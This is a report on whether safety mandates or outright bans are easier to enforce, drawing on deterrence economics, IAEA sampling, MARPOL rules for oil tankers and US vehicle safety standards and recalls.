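# Safety Mandates and Technology Bans: Which Are Easier to Enforce

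## What mandates and bans are, and how each is enforced

Governments limit dangerous technologies in two main ways. A safety mandate allows a technology only if people build, test or run it in a specified way. A ban forbids people to make, hold, sell or use it, either entirely or above some limit. Cars and meat plants are subject to mandates, and chemical weapons are banned. Governments have tried or considered both approaches for encryption, biological research and artificial intelligence (AI). Under either, someone has to find the people who break the rule and act against them. People disagree about which is easier to enforce. In the debate over AI, for instance, some argue that stopping development would be easier than regulating it.

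### Forms of mandate and ban

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts mandates into three forms by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. A design requirement governs what the firm does or installs, such as a duty to put up a hazard sign in a certain colour scheme (Coglianese, *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*). A performance standard governs the output, requiring the product to reach a stated result in a test but letting the maker choose the design. Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles must meet such a standard. A process duty governs planning by requiring the firm to carry out and document a procedure. The United States Department of Agriculture imposed one on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of production, pick the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record whether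 it stayed within the limits.

These forms leave an inspector with different work. Anyone can see that a sign has the wrong colours. This is an artifact check, in which the inspector only has to examine the object, without watching its use or trusting its maker. A child-resistant bottle cap has to be tested with children. For a process duty, the inspector mostly reads documents. A plant can keep good documents and still ship bad meat, so the department's inspectors may also take their own samples. Under a Massachusetts law, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less and have an authorised planner certify it. They do not have to follow the plan, so a firm can comply without reducing its use.

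Coglianese and Lazer also explain when each form is practical. Performance standards suit cases where government can measure the output cheaply. Design requirements suit industries whose firms are similar and whose technology changes slowly. Process duties make most sense where neither condition holds, so regulators tend to use them in fields where checking is already hard.

Bans can apply to the development, possession, sale or use of something. Many countries forbid the development of human reproductive cloning. Drug laws forbid possession, licensing laws forbid the sale of alcohol to children, and traffic laws forbid the use of a hand-held phone while driving. Some bans apply only above a threshold, as drink-driving limits do. Under a ban on possession, the object itself is the evidence, but a ban on use leaves the object legal, so the police must catch the driver in the act.

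Many rules are both mandates and bans. An emissions limit is a performance standard for a factory that emits less than the limit and a ban for one that emits more. A mandate that nobody can meet works as a ban, and legislators have sometimes knowingly accepted this. A United States Senate report of 1970 held that existing sources of air pollution should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down" (cited in Markell and Glicksman, 2014, *A Holistic Look at Agency Enforcement*). Conversely, a ban with licences works as a mandate. The American water pollution law of 1972 made any discharge without a permit unlawful, then gave each municipal sewage plant a permit to keep discharging within limits. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles, 2022), by the former head of enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that a little over 20 years later 99 per cent of the country's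 16,024 plants met the treatment requirement. Unlike an ordinary mandate, a licensed ban puts a plant without a permit in violation from the start, so the inspector need not show that its waste water did any harm.

### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement has five steps: define the violation, find the parties the rule covers, detect violations, prove them, and punish or prevent them. Other lists differ mainly in how finely they divide the process. Markell and Glicksman quote a 1992 EPA manual that lists eight components and a scheme from Stephen Breyer's book on regulation that lists three: standards, monitoring, and some motive to comply.

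An error in a rule's definition undermines every later step of enforcement. In 1995 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA case against General Electric because the agency's rules had not made the duty clear enough. A ban can be easier to define than a mandate, since "none" is a shorter rule than "no more than this much, measured in this way", but this depends on distinguishability, or how easily people can tell the permitted and forbidden versions of a technology apart. Where the forbidden thing closely resembles a legal one, a ban needs as long a definition as a mandate does.

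Mandates are usually easier to enforce at the second step, because manufacturers who want to sell openly have a reason to register, which gives the regulator a list of names to start from. Makers of a banned product have no such reason. Even under a mandate, though, compiling the list takes work. The EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme covers about 8,000 facilities with 98 per cent compliance, and Giles notes that the agency puts considerable effort into finding facilities that should have reported but have not.

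An inspector can see a violation and still be unable to prove it. Finding a banned product is enough to prove a violation of a total ban, but proving that a product violates a mandate requires testing it, unless the rule arranges for the proof in advance. The water law did this by requiring each sewage plant to sample its own discharge and report the figures under penalty of perjury, so a violation is proved when a reported figure exceeds the legal limit.

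The last step need not involve punishment. Paraquat is a weedkiller that can kill with one sip. Between 2000 and the time of Giles's account, 17 people in the United States, three of them children, died after accidentally drinking paraquat that someone had poured into a drinks container. Pouring it there was already illegal, and only certified applicators were allowed to use it, but inspectors were not going to search garages for relabelled bottles. In 2016 the EPA required containers from which the liquid can pass only into spraying equipment, a design requirement that takes up less than a page. This mandate on a few manufacturers blocked a practice that a ban on the conduct of many users could not stop.

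### What counts as easier to enforce

Four quantities bear on whether one rule is easier to enforce than another: the compliance rate, the detection probability (the chance that the enforcer finds a given violation), the cost of inspection, and the time to respond.

The compliance rate has proved extremely difficult to use as a measure of enforcement, although Markell and Glicksman report that some regard it as the holy grail. One reason is that nobody observes it directly. Giles asked many people, some with whole careers in environmental protection, to guess the rate of serious violation of environmental rules, and most said 5 to 10 per cent. The data show a rate of 25 per cent or more for most rules, and the EPA has no figure for many others. A high reported compliance rate can therefore mean that firms obey or that inspectors miss violations, so it needs to be read together with the probability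 of detection.

An enforcer's response time matters most when a violation is hard to undo. To stop a violation, the enforcer must notice and act within the breakout time, which is the interval between a party's decision to break a rule and its possession of the forbidden capability. An enforcer that takes longer can only punish the violator afterward.

How easy a rule is to enforce is separate from how easy it is to pass and how much harm it prevents. A legislature may struggle for decades to pass a ban that the police then find simple to apply. When American regulators first set the standard for child-resistant containers, the makers complied, but many adults could not open the containers. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts that frustrated adults who did get their aspirin open left it open, which raised the risk of poisoning children. The standard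 worked against its purpose until regulators added a test for adults.

### Detection, penalty and gain

The standard account of why people obey rules comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In the simplest version, let g be the gain from violating a rule, F the penalty, and p the probability that the enforcer detects and proves the violation. The violator expects g − pF. The rule deters when that is zero or less:

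p × F ≥ g

Mandates and bans differ sharply in how much a violator gains. Someone who breaks a mandate saves the cost of complying, while someone who breaks a ban keeps the whole value of the technology. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to its owner, safe construction costs 5, and the penalty for any violation is 50. The penalty deters violations of the mandate once the probability of detection reaches 0.1. It can't deter violations of the ban, because a violator who is certain to be caught still comes out 50 ahead.

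Different numbers reverse the result. If the ban covers mere possession, every sighting is a violation, and if the state also confiscates assets worth 200, the ban deters at p = 0.5. That detection rate may be achievable if the object is large and conspicuous. If the mandate relies on a test that catches only 5 per cent of violators, its expected penalty is 2.5, so violating it to save 5 is profitable.

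| Rule | Gain (g) | Penalty (F) | Detection needed (g/F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with a fine | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | Cannot deter |
| Mandate with a sound test | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | Deters if p is at least 0.1 |
| Ban with forfeiture | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | Deters if p is at least 0.5 |
| Mandate with a weak test | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | Fails, since p is 0.05 |

So the smaller temptation under a mandate is a real advantage, but a bad enough test can use it up.

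The model also assumes that violators keep their gain even when they are caught. If the authority takes the gain back, the condition becomes p × (F + g) ≥ g, and the first ban in the table deters at a detection probability of two thirds. Quick seizure can therefore make a ban deter when fines alone would not. In theory, a higher fine can also make up for a weak test. Doubling the fine to 100 would make the failing mandate deter. Markell and Glicksman cite the general rule, which sets the sanction equal to the social harm divided by the probability of successful prosecution. Raising the fine does not work where the violator has too little to lose or where no court can impose the penalty.

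In Becker's model, raising p, the probability of conviction, increases the cost of police and courts. He put American spending on seven major felonies in 1965 at about $500 for each reported offence. He also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to a change in its size, and added that none of the prominent theories explained it. If they are right, p × F overstates how much heavy but rare penalties deter.

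Giles describes a further limit on penalties. Often, she writes, nobody decides to violate a rule, and a serious violation results from a series of poor choices or failures to choose. Penalties have less effect on people who never weighed them against the benefits of breaking the rule.

### What a sample can show

Inspectors seldom check everything, so the detection probability usually depends on sampling. Nuclear inspection has the most developed mathematics for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and it starts from declared items: containers, sites or stocks that their owner has reported. If a state declares N items, r of them are defective (some material is missing), and inspectors draw n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item is

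P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r

The formula rearranges one that Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann give for choosing the sample size in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. The sample misses each defective item with probability 1 − n/N, and the violator goes undetected only if it misses all r. With 1,000 items, a sample of 100 and 10 defective items, P = 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The formula is approximate because draws without replacement are not quite independent, but the error is small. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact formula lowers the IAEA's required sample by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

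The required sample size depends heavily on r, the number of defective items. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors must sample about 259 of the 1,000 items if ten are defective, and 950 if only one is.

To detect a violation by sampling, an inspector must both select a defective item and recognise the defect. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, treat the probabilities of these two steps separately and allow the violator to exploit the difference between them. If the violator takes a lot of material from a few containers, the defects are easy to recognise but inspectors are unlikely to sample them. If the violator takes a little from many containers, inspectors are likely to sample a defect but may miss it, because IAEA procedure counts a reading as a defect only when it is more than three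 standard deviations from the declared value. The agency therefore reports the lowest detection probability across all such strategies. For a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 declared cylinders and 137 measurements, Bevill and colleagues found that a diverter who split the theft between two kinds of cylinder had an 11.2 per cent chance of being detected.

The same logic applies to the mandate with a weak test. If the test detects a bad item 5 per cent of the time, even an inspector who examines all 1,000 items has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten bad ones, provided the test's errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, as they would with a flaw common to a whole product line, the chance stays at 5 per cent however many items the inspector examines.

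This arithmetic covers only declared items. N counts what the owner has reported, so a container in a secret warehouse has no chance of selection even if inspectors examine every item on the list. The IAEA therefore treats the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material anywhere in the state as separate things to detect. After undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states, the agency began in 1993 to strengthen its checks on whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led in 1997 to a model agreement, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Even with a protocol in force, the agency often does not reach a conclusion about undeclared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports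 that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force that year. The agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and for 61 only that the declared material did.

Under a mandate or a numerical limit, inspectors can check a sample of the items on a declared list, which is the easy part of enforcement. But there may also be a secret stock, so an inspector who finds an item must work out whether it was declared. A total ban leaves no declared list to sample, so the enforcer has to search, and its chance of success depends on how large, hot, loud or traceable the forbidden activity is, though anything it finds is a violation.

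### Features of an enforceable rule

Legal scholars Markell and Glicksman argue that five features make a rule enforceable: clarity, achievability, verifiability, a suitable mix of sanctions and rewards, and public legitimacy. Their evidence comes mostly from environmental law. When Colorado taught small producers of hazardous waste what the rules required, compliance improved so much that the need for enforcement fell dramatically. In Massachusetts, drinking-water suppliers that had to report their compliance record to customers committed fewer violations. The features can also conflict. A single threshold for all firms is clear, but it ignores differences between them, and each exception added for fairness makes the rule harder to understand and check.

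Giles argues that a rule's design mostly determines the compliance rate, before any inspection takes place, and that the best rules make compliance the easiest option. Her main example is a pair of rules for the same coal-fired power plants. The Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, required each plant to hold one tradable allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. Meters measured emissions continuously. When a meter failed, the company had to buy allowances for an assumed figure that was probably well above its actual emissions. At the end of the year the agency compared emissions with allowances, and any shortfall brought an automatic penalty higher than the price of the missing allowances. In terms of the deterrence condition, p was close to 1 and F was always larger than g. Reported compliance exceeded 99 per cent. By contrast, under New Source Review, which requires plants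 to fit modern pollution controls when they make major changes, more than 70 per cent of the largest coal-fired companies were in serious violation.

The companies were the same, so their culture cannot explain the difference, but the cost of complying might explain part of it. Giles notes that rail deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheap, so obeying the acid rain rule cost less than anyone had forecast, while new pollution controls are expensive. The comparison is good evidence that a rule's structure matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

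An enforcement design that works for one rule may not work for another. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that rules about results work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor the result. The acid rain rule avoided this problem because meters in chimneys could measure the gas. California applied much of the same design, including continuous meters, electronic reports and harsh assumptions for missing data, to a more varied set of polluters. The equipment malfunctioned early on, the sources differed too much for a single method of calculation, and the penalties were not automatic. The state ended up inspecting and auditing every facility every year.

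## Oil tankers: required equipment against limits on discharge

In Giles's comparison of power plants, companies obeyed the cheaper rule. With oil tankers, they obeyed the more expensive one. From the late 1970s, the same ships were subject to two kinds of rule meant to cut the same pollution. One limited how much oil a crew could discharge at sea, and the other required owners to install certain equipment. In *Regime Design Matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) compared how well the industry obeyed each. Since both rules bound the same industry and countries over roughly the same years, his study is probably the cleanest test of how much artifact checks improve compliance.

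### Why tankers discharged oil

After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil clings to the tank walls. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts it at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. For the voyage back, crews used to fill some of the empty cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out the others. Both jobs left a mixture of oil and water, which captains pumped overboard because that was the cheapest way to dispose of it. By the 1970s tankers were discharging an estimated million tons of oil a year into the sea this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

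The financial incentive to stop discharging oil depended on who owned the cargo. An oil company carrying its own oil lost whatever went overboard. Independent shipowners, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, charged by the amount of oil loaded rather than delivered, so the lost oil cost them nothing.

Tankers could reduce their oil discharges cheaply with load-on-top, a procedure that Shell's shipping arm promoted in the 1960s. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, drains off the water from beneath the oil, and loads the next cargo on top of what is left. This needs no new equipment. Mitchell's 1994 article estimates that it could earn an oil company almost $15,000 a trip, and the 1995 case study puts the possible saving from careful operation at $17,000.

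### The two sets of rules

Governments agreed on the discharge limits in 1969, and they took effect in 1978. They are now part of MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships. Within 50 miles of a coast, a captain may discharge only ballast clean enough to leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, the limit was 60 litres of oil per mile in the years Mitchell studied, and an amendment halved it from 1993. The strictest limit applies to the total discharged over a whole ballast voyage, which may not exceed 1/15,000th of the ship's cargo capacity, or 1/30,000th for newer tankers built under MARPOL. An older tanker that carries 100,000 tons may discharge less than 7 tons of the 400 or so that cling to its tanks.

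The equipment rules came from MARPOL, which governments negotiated in 1973, and from a protocol of 1978. They covered two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks have their own piping, so ballast water never touches the cargo oil. Crude oil washing equipment sprays the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water during unloading, and the residue goes ashore with the cargo. The equipment an owner had to install depended on the ship's age.

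| Large tankers built | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing, by 1985 |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks |
| After 1982 | Both |

Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, took up cargo space, and gave the owner nothing in return. Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea equally well for less. In 1978 one analyst predicted that the cost would make compliance "negligible". Crude oil washing, by contrast, saved the operator about $9,000 a voyage.

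### Who checked, and where

To enforce the first two discharge limits, a government had to patrol the sea with ships and aircraft. A patrol that found a slick often could not tell which tanker had left it. Even when the patrol identified the tanker, the government still had to show that the discharge had exceeded the limit. For a discharge on the high seas, the case then went to the flag state, the country where the owner had registered the ship. Flag states earn fees from registration and risk losing them if they prosecute. Captains also had to record discharges in a book that port authorities could inspect, but this check relied on violators to report their own discharges.

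Mitchell reports that between 1983 and 1990, governments dropped 36 per cent of cases in territorial seas for lack of evidence, and convicted and fined fewer than a third of all the violators they detected. Of the cases they referred to flag states, fewer than 15 per cent ended in a fine. The average fine never exceeded $7,000. Even if patrols had spotted every slick, a one-in-three chance of a $7,000 fine would make the expected penalty in the deterrence condition only about $2,300.

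The limit on total discharge was much easier to check. A tanker that arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue on the way, and an inspector could see this by looking into the tanks. But the tankers loaded in oil-exporting countries, most of which cared little about marine pollution, and a port that inspected risked losing business to a neighbour that did not. An official of an oil companies' shipping forum told Mitchell there was no record of anyone using this limit in a prosecution.

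Many more parties were in a position to check a tanker's equipment than its discharges. To put a tanker into service, an owner needs a shipyard, an insurer and a classification society, a private body whose ship surveys insurers rely on. Each of them would know before the ship sailed if a ballast tank were missing. MARPOL also required the flag state, or a classification society acting for it, to survey the tanker and issue a pollution prevention certificate. Inspectors in any port could then ask for the certificate and look at the equipment. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. All of them checked the certificate, even those whose governments had voted against segregated tanks.

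### Compliance with each rule

Mitchell measured compliance with the equipment rules using Clarkson's *Tanker Register*, a commercial database that lists the equipment on each ship. Of the large tankers in the fleet at the end of 1991, 94 per cent of those built before 1980 had one of the two devices, 98 per cent of those built from 1980 to 1982 had segregated tanks, and 98 per cent of those built later had both devices. Tankers from all nations complied, including nations that had opposed the rule. The register omits old tankers that owners scrapped instead of refitting, but scrapping a ship also complied with the rule.

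The evidence on discharges is poorer. It comes mainly from oil company surveys covering 1972 to 1977, when the companies' own tankers discharged on average about three times the 1/15,000th limit, and independent tankers about thirty times. The surveys ended before the limit took legal effect in 1978, so they cannot show directly how many ships later broke it. For the later period, Mitchell relies on admissions by independent shipowners, studies of slicks and dead seabirds, and two National Academy of Sciences studies, which assumed that 50 per cent of the fleet was violating the limit in 1981 and 15 to 20 per cent in 1989. Better data would not have closed the gap in compliance between the two rules in the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade the gap may have been much narrower than the survey figures suggest.

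The treaty was only part of the reason for the higher compliance on crude oil washing, because washing paid for itself. Given the choice, owners of tankers built before 1980 installed washing equipment on 89 per cent of their ships and segregated tanks on 36 per cent. Owners of ships built from 1980 to 1982 put washing equipment on 95 per cent of them, though they were not required to. Segregated tanks are better evidence of the treaty's effect, since nobody had a commercial reason to want them and nearly everyone who had to install them did.

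Mitchell argues against another explanation, American power. The United States had pushed the equipment rule through by threatening to impose its own, but it built less than 5 per cent of new tankers, registered less than 7 per cent and took less than 20 per cent of the world's oil imports. Japan, which had opposed segregated tanks, had a larger share of all three. An American rule alone would probably have led owners to equip only enough ships for the American trade.

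### Why owners obeyed the dearer rule

Part of Mitchell's explanation is that the equipment rule gave an owner few chances to break it. A tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years can exceed the discharge limit 300 times, but its owner decides only once whether to install ballast tanks. That decision also needs the cooperation of a shipyard, a surveyor and an insurer. As a Shell official told Mitchell, tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance".

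The penalty for equipment violations was also heavier than for illegal discharges, and easier to impose. MARPOL obliged port states to detain or bar any tanker that lacked the required equipment or carried a false certificate. Detention cost the operator several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. Port states could detain a ship without a trial or help from the flag state. Only a few countries did so, but they were large oil importers, and owners who wanted to trade there could not risk detention. None of these countries detained ships for equipment violations until MARPOL came into force in 1983. Fines for illegal discharges did not rise much at the same time, which suggests that the countries began detaining ships because of the new legal power rather than a general hardening of attitudes.

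Enforcing the equipment rules was also cheap, because it added only a few items to inspections that classification societies and port authorities already carried out. Patrols at sea would have needed new funding, and most developed countries never set up large patrols.

Mitchell gives most weight to prevention at the shipyard. If fear of punishment had been the main cause of compliance, he argues, some owners would have tried trading without the equipment to find out which countries were serious, and compliance would have risen only after the first detentions. He found no such pattern. The argument is plausible, but the two rules also differed in the use of detention and the ease of inspection, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of prevention.

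The tanker case does show that having something physical to inspect is not enough by itself. Clean tanks in a loading port were about as visible as a missing ballast tank, but nobody acted on them. Mitchell argues that whoever enforces a rule needs the incentive, the practical ability and the legal authority to do it. The countries able to act on clean tanks lacked the incentive. The equipment rule worked because inspectors could check for the equipment anywhere, including in the importing countries that wanted to enforce the rule.

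### Mandates, bans and objects

The tanker study compares a design requirement with limits on conduct, rather than a mandate with a ban. Only the limit near the coast resembles a ban, since any visible oil violates it. Supporters of that limit expected it to help enforcement because every sighting of a discharge would be evidence of a violation. Enforcers did not have to measure the oil, but they still had to identify the ship, and tankers often escaped conviction even when the authorities had aerial photographs.

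Governments could have written the equipment rule as a ban on trading in large tankers without segregated tanks. The same surveyors and port inspectors would have enforced it in the same way, presumably with similar success. The result therefore suggests that rules about durable objects are easier to enforce than rules about acts at sea, whether they are worded as mandates or bans. It also depended on owners being able to buy compliant tankers, because they wanted to trade openly, which required certificates.

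How far the result extends to other technologies is less certain. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that a treaty may succeed because it addresses an easy problem, and that the problem also influences which rules governments choose. He notes, for example, that few facilities make the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but millions of people could trade in endangered species, so the wildlife treaty is much harder to enforce. Tankers are closer to the ozone case because there are few shipyards and classification societies. The 1994 article adds that no comparable device exists for protecting wildlife, and that the tanker equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth.

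### Misuse of installed equipment

A register shows whether a ship has a device, but not whether the crew uses it. How much this matters depends on the device. Segregated tanks keep oil and ballast apart whatever the crew intends, but other equipment depends on an honest operator. For example, tankers must also carry monitors that measure the oil in the water they discharge and stop the flow when the oil content reaches 15 parts per million, but a crew can bypass a monitor or leave it broken.

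*Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities*, from the National Academies, estimates that the tanker fleet of 1999 would discharge 7,396 tonnes of cargo oil a year if every ship obeyed MARPOL, and 36,437 tonnes with plausible rates of violation. About 8 per cent of the tankers account for some 80 per cent of the higher figure, which is still less than a twentieth of the million tons of the 1970s. The estimates also imply that a crude oil tanker with a bypassed or broken monitor discharges about 38 tonnes a year if it has segregated tanks or a double hull, and roughly 500 tonnes if it has neither. These numbers rest on assumed compliance rates, not measurements at sea, but they indicate that the required tanks limit the discharge even when the crew cheats.

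Much of the remaining illegal oil comes from the engines of ships of every type. Crist (2003), in *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), identifies sludge from heavy fuel oil as the largest source. Ships must burn it in an approved incinerator or pay a port to take it. In Crist's examples, an operator who neglects the treatment equipment and dumps the waste could save about $50,000 to nearly $400,000 a year. Crist estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the world fleet persistently broke the environmental rules, and reports that nearly half of the ships port inspectors examined violated at least one rule on oil, though often not seriously.

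Regulators have responded in part with more design requirements. The International Maritime Organization's *Amendments to Annex I of MARPOL 73/78* forbid sludge tank pipes from connecting directly overboard, except for a standard discharge fitting. Inspectors can look for an illegal pipe, but they cannot watch the crew every night. The amendments also let a port authority allow a tanker with a defective monitor to make one ballast voyage before going for repair, so a broken monitor is not always a violation.

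Satellites have since made discharges much easier to detect. According to the Pulitzer Center, research at Florida State University found that any ship's slick large enough for a satellite to see exceeds the legal limit at least a thousandfold. Journalists from the Guardian and Watershed Investigations compared a satellite count of ships' slicks between 2014 and 2019 with the pollution incidents on record for those years. PML's *Only 0.5% of 90,000 oil slicks reported over five-year period, analysis finds* (2025) states that the satellite count was about 90,000, of which only 0.5 per cent had been reported. This figure measures reporting rather than compliance, because nobody knows how many voyages left no slick. It is also not evidence that segregated tanks failed, because it covers all ships and many of the slicks came from bilge water, the oily water that collects at the bottom of a hull.

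Identifying the ship is still difficult. SkyTruth's *What is Cerulean?* describes a system that finds slicks in radar images and compares them with the positions of nearby vessels, but a person must verify each match. Some ships do not broadcast their position. SkyTruth's *Dark Vessels Q&A* (2025) explains that these still appear in radar images as bright spots, because metal reflects the signal strongly. A bright spot shows that a ship was near the slick but does not identify it.

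Rules are harder to enforce on tankers that carry sanctioned oil, because threatening to withhold insurance or port entry works only on owners who need them. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that more than 1,600 of the world's nearly 7,500 oil tankers took part in this trade between January 2021 and November 2023. SourceMaterial's *Shadow fleet slicks test limits of EU sanctions* (2025) reports that Russian-linked tankers kept leaving slicks near Europe after the European Union and the United Kingdom had each added more than 400 ships to their sanctions lists. A tanker built with segregated tanks keeps them when it is sold into this fleet, but its new owner has less reason to maintain the monitor or pay a port to take the sludge.

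## Vehicle safety standards and the Volkswagen test fraud

Few of the features that make a car safe are as easy to check as a tanker's segregated ballast tanks, which an inspector can see. Someone has to crush a roof, for example, to learn whether it will hold up in a rollover. Most car rules are therefore performance standards, and enforcing them depends on tests.

### Self-certification in the United States

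The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires federal standards to be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms". In practice, a standard has to describe a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but does not approve cars. Under self-certification, manufacturers declare that their cars meet every standard and can then sell them.

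NHTSA checks vehicles after they go on sale. Its *OVSC Mission* describes how the compliance office picks models each year, buys them from ordinary dealers so that it gets what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. Some standards, such as those for bonnet latches, window glass and dashboard controls, only require the laboratory to inspect the part. Others require braking, flammability or crash tests.

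If a car fails, the maker may examine it, question the laboratory staff and check the calibration of the instruments. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether the evidence justifies a formal investigation. The maker usually recalls the cars at some point in this process, notifying the owners and repairing the fault for free. If the maker refuses, NHTSA must hold a public hearing before making a final decision of noncompliance. The agency can also seek fines, which in 2025 were limited to about $28,000 per violation and $139 million for a related series of violations. A recall can cost more than the maximum fine, since a $100 repair on two million cars costs $200 million.

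Buying one or two cars of a model is enough for the office to catch a design fault, because every car of that model has it. A sample that small will almost never include a defect that occurs in one car out of a thousand, such as a bad weld.

For faults of the second kind, NHTSA relies on complaints, crash reports and data that makers must file. The act also requires makers to recall any car with a safety defect, even if it meets every standard. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) has criticised NHTSA's work on defects. Its *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 recommendations on how the agency analyses defects, and NHTSA accepted ten in full. Another DOT OIG audit, *Weaknesses in NHTSA's Training and Guidance Limit Its Ability*, examined how the agency sets and enforces the standards themselves.

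### What the recall figures show

NHTSA (2026) counted 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, and separates those that the agency influenced from those that makers began without it.

| Reason for recall, 2025 | Recalls | Vehicles | Recalls influenced by NHTSA | Vehicles in those recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety defect | 649 | 21.8 million | 86 | 12.9 million |
| Breach of a standard | 242 | 7.5 million | 16 | 1.9 million |
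| Total | 891 | 29.3 million | 102 | 14.8 million |

In 2025, manufacturers began 226 of the 242 recalls for breach of a standard without NHTSA's influence. The agency had influenced 80 of 155 such recalls in 2008 and one of 175 in 2021, which covered 72 vehicles. Manufacturers may have become better at reporting their own violations, or the agency may be finding fewer of the violations they do not report. Recalls begun without the agency's influence rose from 75 in 2008 to 226 in 2025, which is some evidence for the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

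NHTSA now has fewer people to look for violations. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows staff falling from 782 in fiscal 2025 to 590 in 2026, with a request for 544 in 2027. Programme funds for enforcement, which exclude salaries, fell from $19.3 million in 2025 to $15.7 million in 2026. The 2026 amount is roughly a dollar for each of the about 16 million new vehicles Americans buy a year.

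A recall also does nothing for a car until the owner brings it in. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), makers repaired an average of 65.8 per cent of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. For vehicles up to three years old the figure is about 87 per cent. Older cars change hands more often, their owners take them to dealers less, and some still on the maker's list have been exported or scrapped. The agency cannot make owners get the repair. Federal law forbids selling a new car before the recall repair is done, but allows selling a used one.

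### Automatic emergency braking, from rule to remedy

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2016 twenty makers promised to put AEB on at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles, under an agreement negotiated by NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. The agreement required only modest performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both, and a car that met the second condition could still hit the one in front.

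Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Most cars should need only better software, though the agency expected about 5 per cent to need a second sensor.

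The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires that the car not touch the target in any of its tests. In one of them the laboratory drives towards a stationary dummy car, and the measured part of the run begins five seconds before the collision would occur. The starting distance is

L = 5.0 × (v_car − v_target)

with speeds in metres per second. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, the run therefore starts 111 metres away. The test driver holds the speed until the warning sounds, then releases the accelerator within half a second and leaves the braking to the car. The run ends when the car stops short of the target or hits it. In a second version, at up to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes, one second after the warning.

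Pedestrian tests use mannequins, in daylight and in near darkness. Another test uses a steel plate, like those that cover roadworks, to check that the automatic braking system does not brake sharply for a harmless object.

The laboratory may choose any speed within the stated range, so a maker cannot tune its software to a single speed. But the standard fixes most other conditions. The track is dry and straight, there is no rain or fog, and in daylight tests the sun is not low ahead of the car. The system must also work at speeds up to 145 km/h, although no collision test goes above 100 km/h. These details make the result repeatable, which the 1966 act requires, but they also let a maker know the test conditions in advance.

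If a new model hits the dummy once the standard is in force, the laboratory reports the failure, the maker has a chance to dispute it, and the investigation goes ahead. If the maker then recalls the model, it must write to the registered owners within 60 days of notifying NHTSA. The repair would probably be new software, or a new sensor if the hardware is inadequate.

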